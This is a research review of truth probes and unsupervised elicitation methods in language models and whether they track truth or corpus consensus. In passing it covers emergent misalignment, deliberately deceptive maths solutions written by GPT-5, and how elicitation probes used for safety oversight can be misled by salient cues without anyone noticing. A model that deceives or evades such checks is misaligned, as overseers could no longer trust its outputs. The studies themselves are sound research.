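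The bottom row shows emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise their perpetrators, while the percentages cover a wider range of false and immoral statements. Scores for ordinary factual falsehoods barely changed.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score only reflects what is written in the corpus. Training on medical advice unrelated to history changed neither the facts of the Holocaust nor the written record of it, yet denials of it scored higher. This might happen if the score tracked what some default speaker would endorse and the training had changed that speaker. But having the model play Darwin also changes the speaker, and it affected the score far less. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects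 a character the model can already produce, while training on the harmful advice partly changes its picture of the world. Some of the rise may not concern facts, since praise for a dictator is partly a value judgment.

They also caution that the probes may track coherence or likelihood, and may measure something different on past beliefs, which sound more plausible than the claim that Paris is in Spain. Past beliefs already had a rescaled score of about 0.38 before the model had any training in character.

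Even with a flawless probe, these statements could not distinguish truth from corpus consensus. Llama's corpus extends into the 2020s, and most modern text about the aether asserts or implies that it does not exist, so a signal for truth and a signal for consensus would both be low on a statement that it does. The instructions to Claude even defined falsehood by consensus, asking for statements that are "Objectively FALSE by modern scientific/historical consensus". The scores do, however, count against a signal that tracks what past sources endorsed.

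### Models trained only on old text

When a corpus ends before an error was corrected, the consensus it records differs from the truth. Several groups have trained language models from scratch on such corpora, mostly to study history or to test forecasts without hindsight. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained mainly on books from Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the larger Talkie-1930. A team of economic historians built the Ranke-4B models, and *GPT-1905* is a smaller model whose training text stops just before Einstein's paper on special relativity. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describe similar models for Polish and Classical Chinese.

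| Model | Weights | Tokens in the corpus | Where the corpus ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | 3.3 billion | about 40 billion | before 1905 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |

Nobody seems to have published a truth probe for any of these models. Most existing tests measure how well a model's output fits the text of its period.

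Luo and colleagues measured how many bits per byte each model needed to encode descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia, dated between 1700 and 2025. Bits per byte is the usual training loss adjusted for length. The historical models needed more bits for events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model needed about the same number for every period. All the events really happened, so the test cannot show whether a model predicts real later events better than invented ones.

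Liu's results show that this kind of surprise depends on how much text the corpus contains about events. Liu selected a corpus to end in 1840, but events were already becoming harder for the model to predict before that date. The court records that dominate the corpus for the period stop in 1820, so it contains less text about the events of 1825 than about those of 1815, though both are equally real. When Liu added later court records to a smaller model's corpus, events after 1840 became easier to predict, and the smaller model's two versions began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records begin.

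Other tests reward a model for fitting its period. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions and took nearly all the correct answers from texts of 1831 to 1930. Some questions require the model to decline because nobody yet knew the answer. On fill-in-the-blank questions, Talkie preferred the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a modern Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Such a test would penalize a model for anticipating relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also uses Talkie, but with questions about morality rather than facts. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, which is roughly what text from before 1931 would suggest.

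*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* comes closest to a test of later discoveries. Its developer took a model trained on text from before 1900 and trained it further, with rewards, to explain observations that nineteenth-century physics could not, such as the photoelectric effect. The model scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation. But the prompts supply the observations, and the rewards apply a standard from outside the text, so the score is weak evidence of what the model had learned from the old text alone.

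### A test with the aether

A researcher could fit a truth probe to TypewriterLM using sentences that people would judge the same way in 1913 and today, such as sentences about where cities are, and then use the probe to score "The aether transmits light". The table gives the score we would expect from each kind of signal. Its last column uses a sentence for which the old text contains much better evidence.

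| What the signal follows | "The aether transmits light", modern corpus | "The aether transmits light", corpus to 1913 | "The continents have drifted apart", corpus to 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | low | low | high |
| Corpus consensus | low | high | low |
| Coherence | low | high | uncertain |
| Endorsement by an encyclopedia of 1880 | high | high | low |

Most of TypewriterLM's corpus dates from the nineteenth century, when physicists took the aether for granted, so a consensus signal would be high for the claim that the aether exists. A coherence signal would probably be high too, because light behaves like a wave and every other wave known at the time travelled through something. Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether in 1887, but Lorentz and others adjusted the theory to fit this result and kept the aether.

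A high score for the aether would show that the signal follows the text even when the text is wrong. The signal could still represent truth, like the deceived historian's belief, because physicists with laboratories also believed in the aether. A low score would be very surprising, and the first explanation to check would be later text in the corpus. TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to catalogues that date a journal by the year it began, which allowed later volumes to pass their filter.

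The sentence about continents would make a fairer test. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists still rejected the idea in 1930, partly because nobody knew of a force that could move them. But books of the time describe matching coastlines and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. If Talkie's truth signal were high for drifting continents and low for equally unpopular ideas that turned out to be false, it would reflect evidence that most writers had discounted. The signal could be right about a single sentence by luck, so the test would need many such ideas.

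It would also need a capable model. On a set of easy school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%, TypewriterLM was right 43% of the time and Talkie 56%. A probe might fail on TypewriterLM just because the model had learned very little science.

### Popular misconceptions

Misconceptions seem ideal for separating truth from consensus, because they are false but many people assert them. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans used them to build TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model of the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse. Models learn to predict what people write, and larger ones predict it better, so we would expect them to repeat misconceptions more often.

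Here too, a model's activations can contain information that its answers do not reflect. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues fitted probes to true and false answers from TruthfulQA and steered Alpaca along the directions they found. This raised its rate of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Azaria and Mitchell's result for "The Earth is flat" also supports this.

Sturgeon and colleagues included 200 pairs of statements about conspiracy theories in their tests of emergent misalignment, such as that Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 and that the landing was staged in a Hollywood studio. Across these and the other kinds of statement they tested, truth probes separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99.

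All of this is evidence against the view that the signal follows how often people repeat a sentence, but the signal could still follow corpus consensus. A belief can be popular without being the majority view in text. People who think that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis may mention it in passing, whereas medical sites and lists of common misconceptions deny it at length. Similarly, every ordinary history of space travel implies that the Moon landing happened. A model that represented only what most of the relevant text implies could therefore reject many popular falsehoods.

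To use misconceptions as a real test, a researcher would have to count how many pages in the training text support each answer. OLMo's training text is public, so a researcher could look for questions that most of the relevant pages get wrong and test a truth probe on them. The count would have to include pages that only imply an answer, which makes it much harder than searching for a phrase. Even if the probe classified the minority answer as true, it might be tracking reliable sources rather than the world, because researchers usually learn that a popular belief is false from specialist text, which is probably in the corpus too.

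### Cities in fiction

Bikini Bottom is a city in the Pacific Ocean in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Many pages place it there, although no such city exists. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used statements like this to test how easily they could disturb the way 21 models classify real facts. For comparison, they used statements with made-up names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They counted both kinds of statement as neither true nor false, even when a story supports them.

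In one experiment, the researchers placed 100 of these statements in a prompt before a real fact and asked the model whether the fact was true, false or neither. They then took the real facts that the model had previously called true and calculated the share it no longer called true. The table gives the median share across models. Made-up names have two figures because the researchers created one set spelled like real names and another spelled like fictional ones.

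| Statements in the prompt | Facts about cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true in the story | 17% | 29% |
| Made-up names | 51% and 53% | 49% and 67% |

So unfamiliar nonsense disturbed the answers more than familiar fiction did. This may have little to do with belief, since a person who had just heard 100 serious sentences about made-up places like Norminsk might also suspect that the next question was part of a game.

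In the other experiment, Dies and colleagues refitted a truth probe with the fictional or made-up statements labelled as true. This changed how the probe classified very few real facts: under 2% for cities, 4% for medical facts and 8% for word definitions. These low figures do not show that the models separate fiction from fact, because a probe has thousands of weights and can often classify an extra group of sentences as true while still classifying the original ones as true. How the probe classifies fiction would then depend partly on how the researcher labels it. However, the probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that classified "Peter Pan can fly" as true had no such labels.

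Fiction can reveal whether a signal follows what the nearest text supports, but it is less useful for separating truth from corpus consensus. Pages that place Bikini Bottom in the Pacific usually also describe it as a cartoon setting, so a signal based on the whole corpus could mark it as unreal.

### Facts that changed after training

A modern model can hold outdated facts for the same reason as TypewriterLM, because its corpus ends before the correction. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. They dated each change using Wikidata, a public database. Their six models had 2 to 9 billion weights and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. All six were also trained to follow instructions, so none was strictly a text-only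 model.

For example, when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama-2 named Tom Wolf, whom Josh Shapiro had replaced. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the start of its answer and trained a probe to predict whether the fact had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 on facts it was not trained on. The researchers used only questions about years after the cutoff, so that a late year in the question would not be a clue that the answer had changed.

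Ordinary signals of truth and confidence did not detect these changes. Classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's had an average AUROC of only 0.55, and measures of the model's uncertainty did about as poorly. We would expect this if a truth signal follows the text, in which Wolf was still governor. The test is not clean, though, because the models also got some unchanged facts wrong.

The successful probe might seem to register events that happened after the training text ended, but forecasting could explain its success. Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a formula that ignores the model altogether and gives the probability of a change as

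1 − exp(−ρt),

where ρ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years from the cutoff to the year in the question. If a coaching job changes hands every two years, ρ is 0.5, and the probability of a change within three years is 0.78. For a company that changes owners every twenty years, it is 0.14. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.709 and the probe 0.905. On facts with no earlier change, the formula could only guess, while the probe reached 0.777.

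The probe can do better than the formula without any information about later events. The formula uses only the average rate of change, but text from before September 2022 also showed that Wolf was in his second term and could not run for a third in a row. The probe's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in a large public corpus and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest, as we would expect if it relied on such clues.

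In another test, pairs of models with different cutoffs received identical questions about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases, so the score cannot depend only on the question's wording. But each model had its own probe, and in the data used to fit the probes, these facts were labeled as changed for one model and unchanged for the other. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the labels.

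The activations also differ between wrong answers that text once supported and those the model probably invented. When a fact had changed and the model answered wrongly, a separate probe distinguished real former office-holders from names that matched nobody in the database, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99.

These results count against the crude form of the isolation objection. The probe's score varies with facts that no page in the corpus had reported, because things like term limits affect both what people write before a cutoff and what happens after it. Someone returning from several years on a remote island could make similar guesses about which coaches had lost their jobs. To show contact with the later events themselves, the probe would have to distinguish between coaches who looked equally likely to lose their jobs at the cutoff. If one club dismissed its coach a month later and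 another did not, the probe would have to score the dismissed coach higher, and do the same for many such pairs. A probe of a text-only model could do this only if the model's corpus contained later text or some earlier clue that the researchers had missed.

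## Looking for truth by looking for consistent answers

A supervised truth probe needs statements already labelled true or false. No such labels exist for questions that nobody can answer yet, so some researchers have tried using consistency as the test of truth instead. The alternative systems objection is a reason to expect these methods to have trouble identifying the true answers, because many sets of answers are consistent and most of those sets are false.

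### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called Contrast-Consistent Search. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers expected few features of a model's activations other than truth to have this property. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers turn each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
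2. They run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". Otherwise a probe could simply detect the last word.
4. They fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, choosing the weights that minimise a loss averaged over all the pairs.

If p₊ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ its probability for the "No" text, the loss for one pair is

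L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence. It is the square of the smaller probability, so it is zero only if the probe gives one of the texts a probability of 0. The second term isn't enough by itself either, since a probe could make it zero by calling both texts false. The table shows the loss for several probes on one statement and its negation.

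| "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe in the bottom row puts Paris outside France and has the same loss as the one in the top row. Since the loss doesn't show which side is true, Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires the correct labels. They note that conjunctions could in principle identify the true side. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" always gives a falsehood, so the side on which these conjunctions fall must be the false one.

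On ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

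### Why the loss does not single out truth

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has nothing to do with truth in particular. Take any way of sorting questions into two groups, and let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for questions in the other. Now let the probe give each "Yes" text the probability h and each "No" text the probability 1 − h. The loss is

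[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0.

A probe that sorted questions by whether they mention an animal would minimize the loss, as long as it gave opposite verdicts to the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that swapping any probe's two probabilities on selected questions can produce any set of answers without changing the loss. For 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such sets.

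Conjunctions would not remove this difficulty. Someone could assign truth values to unrelated simple statements by tossing a coin, then work out the value of every "not" and "and" sentence built from them, and the result would be consistent. Conjunctions can determine which of the two groups of statements counts as true, but not which simple statements belong in that group.

The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can compute few of these sortings, and training will find fewer still, so in practice it might still find truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. On ordinary prompts, the probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead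 learned to sort the prompts by the added word, some perfectly. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so these probes must have used a combination of word and answer, such as "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed".

In a more realistic version, the prompt describes a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, shows a review, and says that she thinks it is positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and mostly ignored the review, so they followed endorsement by a source. The prompt invites this, since a speaker who always copies Alice will say whatever she says. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear result. In a subtler experiment, they described only her general views. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes, which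 differed only in their random starting weights, followed her on the texts where her view mattered.

Which feature a probe finds seems to depend on how prominent the feature is, meaning how much of the variation in the activations it accounts for. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most. It does not use the consistency loss, yet it was about 97–98% as effective as the consistency method in the original experiments, so the loss contributed little. When the consistency method found truth, it was because the researchers had chosen questions on which truth was the most prominent difference left.

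### Internal Coherence Maximization

A newer method asks for more than consistency under negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a whole set of examples so that each label is predictable from the others. They call the method Internal Coherence Maximization. Its score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

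P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, a program shows the model all the labelled examples except one and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the results. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

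1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The first two claims contradict each other, as do the last two. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the score works. The sum in I(D) runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each contradiction twice.

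| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Contradictions | Probability of each label given the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0 | 0.90 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0 | 0.70 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0 | 0.40 | −183.3 |
| True, true, true, true | 2 | 0.95 | −14.3 |

The third row scores badly because it mixes two ideas of harmlessness. The second row uniformly reverses the first and is exactly as consistent. It scores lower than the first only because the model has learned how people use the word "harmless".

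With these numbers, calling everything true gets the best score, since identical labels are easy to predict. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score leaves many contradictions, so they repair these separately. Their search works as follows.

1. The program picks a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It chooses another example, favouring those with a logical link to examples it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
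3. If two labels now contradict each other, the program tries every consistent way of labelling that pair and picks the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the new set of labels if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it may still keep the set, but it becomes less likely to do so for larger falls and as the search goes on. This helps the search escape from sets that no single change would improve.
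5. It returns to the second step, sometimes revisiting examples it has already labelled.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and tested them on new examples. For comparison, the table includes models trained on each benchmark's own labels or on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model.

| Task | Benchmark's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-Consistent Search | Internal Coherence Maximization |
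|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers in TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | not reported | 79.7% |

In the task of choosing between replies, each of the benchmark's training labels comes from a single annotator, and the method did better than those annotators. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

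They also built a task on which the method was bound to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model favoured the labelling they wanted, even though it was perfectly coherent.

### How much of the success comes from coherence?

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) reports that much simpler methods come close to the same results. The paper measures the gap between a model's accuracy with no examples in the prompt and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Examples with *random* labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the examples show the model what kind of question it faces. In another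 procedure, the model labels some examples, contradictions among the labels are removed, and the model uses the resulting labels as examples for the next round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap. None of these procedures searches directly for the most mutually predictable labels, although repeated labelling may increase predictability indirectly.

The consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels, which undermines what would otherwise be the most relevant result here, since the questions target popular misconceptions. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if both were really true or both really false. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are labelled false, so the rule required the program to accept or reject them all. A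 model that recognised one wrong answer would then get the other three right without knowing anything about them.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method with its published code. When the task was to choose between replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

### A theory of why it works

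*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation of how a model can improve its answers without outside feedback. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. This equals the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the ones before it. Debate between two copies of a model, in which each revises its argument in response to the other, searches for coherent answers in exactly this sense. Internal Coherence Maximization uses a close variant in which the probability of each label depends on all the other labels.

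Their example is about which sauces people put on burgers and fries. Suppose the probability that someone uses mayonnaise on both is 0.3, and nobody uses it on only one. The other 0.7 is divided equally among the four combinations of mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries, so each has a probability of 0.175. Mustard is then a likelier answer than mayonnaise for burgers, and ketchup is likelier than mayonnaise for fries (0.35 against 0.3 in both cases). But the most coherent *pair* is mayonnaise with mayonnaise, at log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard with ketchup.

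The example also shows that the most coherent set of answers is not always the one with the most correct answers, even by the model's own estimates. Someone who trusted these probabilities would expect to get 0.6 of the two answers right on average by answering "mayonnaise" twice, but 0.7 by answering "mustard" and "ketchup". The paper does not discuss this drawback.

This notion of coherence also differs from the philosophers' because it includes how probable each answer is to begin with, as well as how well the answers support one another. So a set of unrelated truths can score higher than a conspiracy theory whose claims strongly support one another.

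The theory's main guarantees assume that somebody has N correctly labelled examples. A learner then picks the set of answers that best combines accuracy on those examples with coherence. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of that set over all the questions is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ + log₂ e

and χ is the coherence of the *true* answers according to the model. With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if χ is −100, but only about 37% if χ is −1,000. The guarantee is strong only if the model already finds the truth fairly probable.

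Qiu and colleagues also show that the starting model with the best worst-case guarantee of this kind is the one whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. They propose that a pretrained model is the best available approximation. They add that a better worst-case guarantee need not mean better results in practice, and they did not compare coherence with rival methods. For the case with no labelled examples, which matters most here, they offer only a conjecture with a heuristic argument. On their account, the pretrained model has in effect already seen the labelled examples in its training text.

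That last step assumes that the corpus is a sample of correct answers, which is the point at issue in the isolation objection. The assumption is reasonable for the position of Lisbon, but for a much-copied error the pretrained model would closely approximate the wrong answer. The paper considers the worry that the method might settle on a coherent conspiracy theory, and replies that most such theories contradict the pretraining data and so start with a low score. This is a good reply for conspiracy theories that most text rejects, but it relies on the corpus rather than on coherence. The paper leaves open whether the two together always single out one set of answers.

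Their preliminary experiments suggest that coherence can still help identify true answers. In one, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to advanced maths problems and convincing but deliberately wrong ones. A tiny model with 0.6 billion weights gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them directly. The researchers then measured how much more probable solutions to related problems became when the tiny model considered them together, which separates mutual support from initial plausibility. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. In another experiment, a model with 1 billion weights repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems in light of its other answers, and its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. But the average of each run's best round was 45.9%, so accuracy had usually peaked well before the end. Too much optimisation could make the answers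 more coherent but less accurate.

### Three challenges

Most tests of these methods use questions on which truth is easy to find. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They tested Contrast-Consistent Search, principal component analysis, a method related to Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute, and a supervised probe trained only on number comparisons.

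They first tested whether a salient feature other than truth would mislead the methods. They asked models which of two solutions to a maths problem was more correct, and added that a professor had endorsed the answer of one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2, probably because models represent these features less prominently.

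The result was starker in a test with political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly followed political leaning, as it should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely than correctness, and the only exceptions combined many probes. Labelling the statements by leaning was about as coherent as labelling them by correctness, and most methods followed the more prominent labelling regardless of the question.

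The second challenge was an unbalanced set of examples. Contrast-Consistent Search subtracts the average "Yes" activations, which works well if about half of the "Yes" texts are true. If all of them are true, the subtraction can remove the truth signal along with the word "Yes". As expected, the method did much worse when every maths solution in its training set was correct, though it did surprisingly well when every solution was wrong. In detecting malicious computer commands, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. The probe fitted to number comparisons, which did not use those examples, reached 0.87 on the larger of two models.

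For the third challenge, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgments that have no agreed answer. A good method would give the value judgments middling scores, but the methods gave them scores about as extreme as those for the maths. A coherent labelling marks every statement as true or false, whether or not there is a fact to get right.

The researchers also tried a fix from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar pairs of activations and normalises each group separately. It made no appreciable difference to the professor problem. Combining several probes, or adding some supervision from easy questions, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because the people who most need these methods have no correct labels that would reveal when a probe is following the professor.

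### How coherent are language models?

These methods also assume that a model has a reasonably coherent view to find. *Are language models rational?* argues that norms of coherence don't apply to a model trained only to predict text. A belief is defective if it is false, but a pretrained model's internal states are defective only if they make it worse at predicting text. Because its training text contains contradictions, predicting that text well may require states that contradict one another. People are different, on this argument, because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Training a model further to be truthful can give its states a new purpose and make them subject to the norm of consistency.

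The paper also proposes a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. When the model is asked whether the claim is true, its credence is the total probability it gives to answers that agree, divided by the total for answers that agree or disagree. Suppose a model asked whether Lisbon is on the coast gives 0.6 to agreement and 0.2 to disagreement. Its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If it gives 0.3 to each when asked whether Lisbon is *not* on the coast, its credence in the negation is 0.5. The two credences add up to 1.25 rather than 1, so they are incoherent. In related experiments, the same researchers trained a model on partly artificial text with a known amount of contradiction, and the model's probabilities appeared to track that amount.

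A model may be coherent even if nothing requires it to be. Writers usually avoid contradicting themselves within a page, so a model that predicts them well should keep track of what each has committed to. But this would give the model many coherent points of view instead of one, and a search for consistency might find any of them. This may be why probes found Alice's point of view.

For a direct measurement, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes with three categories (true, false and neither) on 12 models tuned to follow instructions. They define the stability of a belief P as

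γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x),

where x ranges over all the other statements that the model does not reject, and t is the lowest probability at which the probe still counts a statement as believed. To estimate Pr(P | x), they probe the sentence "Given x, P". Suppose a model believes that Oslo is in Norway but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief may look as strong as its belief about Paris, yet drop below the threshold once the model takes the Swedish possibility as given.

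For the median model, the average belief about a city's location survived 88% of these tests, compared with 74% for word definitions and 71% for medical facts. The measure also predicted behaviour. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than more stable beliefs of equal strength in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic.

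To test for coherence, the researchers took the probabilities of true, false and neither for P, for x, and for "Given x, P", and calculated the smallest adjustment that would make all nine coherent. Few sets of probabilities were exactly coherent, but the median adjustment was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the topic. This evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because the conditions for coherence are inequalities, which are easier to satisfy than exact equations. The researchers had also trained the probes on conditional sentences labelled by a logical rule, so some of the coherence may come from the probes. All the models had received further training after pretraining, so the main results do not contradict the argument about purely pretrained models.

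### What selects the true labels

When these methods succeed, researchers have usually supplied part of the answer. They choose balanced questions with definite answers, write a prompt that names the property they want, and sometimes use correct labels to decide which side is true or which answers belong together.

Most of the rest comes from the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues ran their search on TruthfulQA with every starting label wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. Coherence alone could not have moved the search from a wrong labelling to its mirror image, because the two are equally coherent. What the model had already learned about which answers to call "true" pulled the labels back, although the leak in the TruthfulQA rule may have helped. The model had learned nothing similar about the sun poems, so the search had nothing to guide it to the right labels.

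This fits C. I. Lewis's condition that each agreeing witness must have some credibility on its own. A pretrained model's separate judgments are credible to the extent that its corpus is, and searching for coherence can then correct the judgments that fit badly with the rest.

Krestnikov's models, trained on mathematics in which one false rule competes with the correct one, would be a good test of this method. When the false rule is more common in the corpus, a search for mutually predictable labels should consistently mark the false solutions as correct. A more interesting test would use the corpus with added steps that check each solution against another kind of mathematics. If the search recovered the correct rules there even when most solutions were false, it would show that coherence can favor a rule other than the most common one.

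## Whether a text-only model's internal states are about the world

"Lisbon is on the coast" can correspond to the world only because "Lisbon" refers to a city. If nothing in a text-only model refers to that city, the model's internal states can't be true or false of it, however well a probe separates the sentences people call true from the ones they call false. Researchers have found something like maps in the activations of language models, and these are a good first case to consider because a map of Portugal is plainly about Portugal.

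### Reading coordinates from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, compiled the names and coordinates of 39,585 places worldwide, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea. They kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They ran each name through the base versions of Llama-2 and recorded the activations at the name's last token. They fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations and tested it on places not used to fit it.

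The table gives the probe's R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that its predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average location scores 0.

| Weights in the model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

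The New York places include schools, churches and bus stops that few people write about, which probably explains the low scores there.

A high R² could come from the probe instead of the model. Suppose the model records only which country each place is in. The probe could learn typical coordinates for France from the training labels, put every French town there, and still do well on the world map. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe many times, leaving out one country each time. For each place in the missing country, they calculated the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Leaving countries out raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest model, still far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right position relative to others but at the wrong coordinates.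 Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own map, and that the probe learns how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They add that a hierarchy of regional labels could produce the same result.

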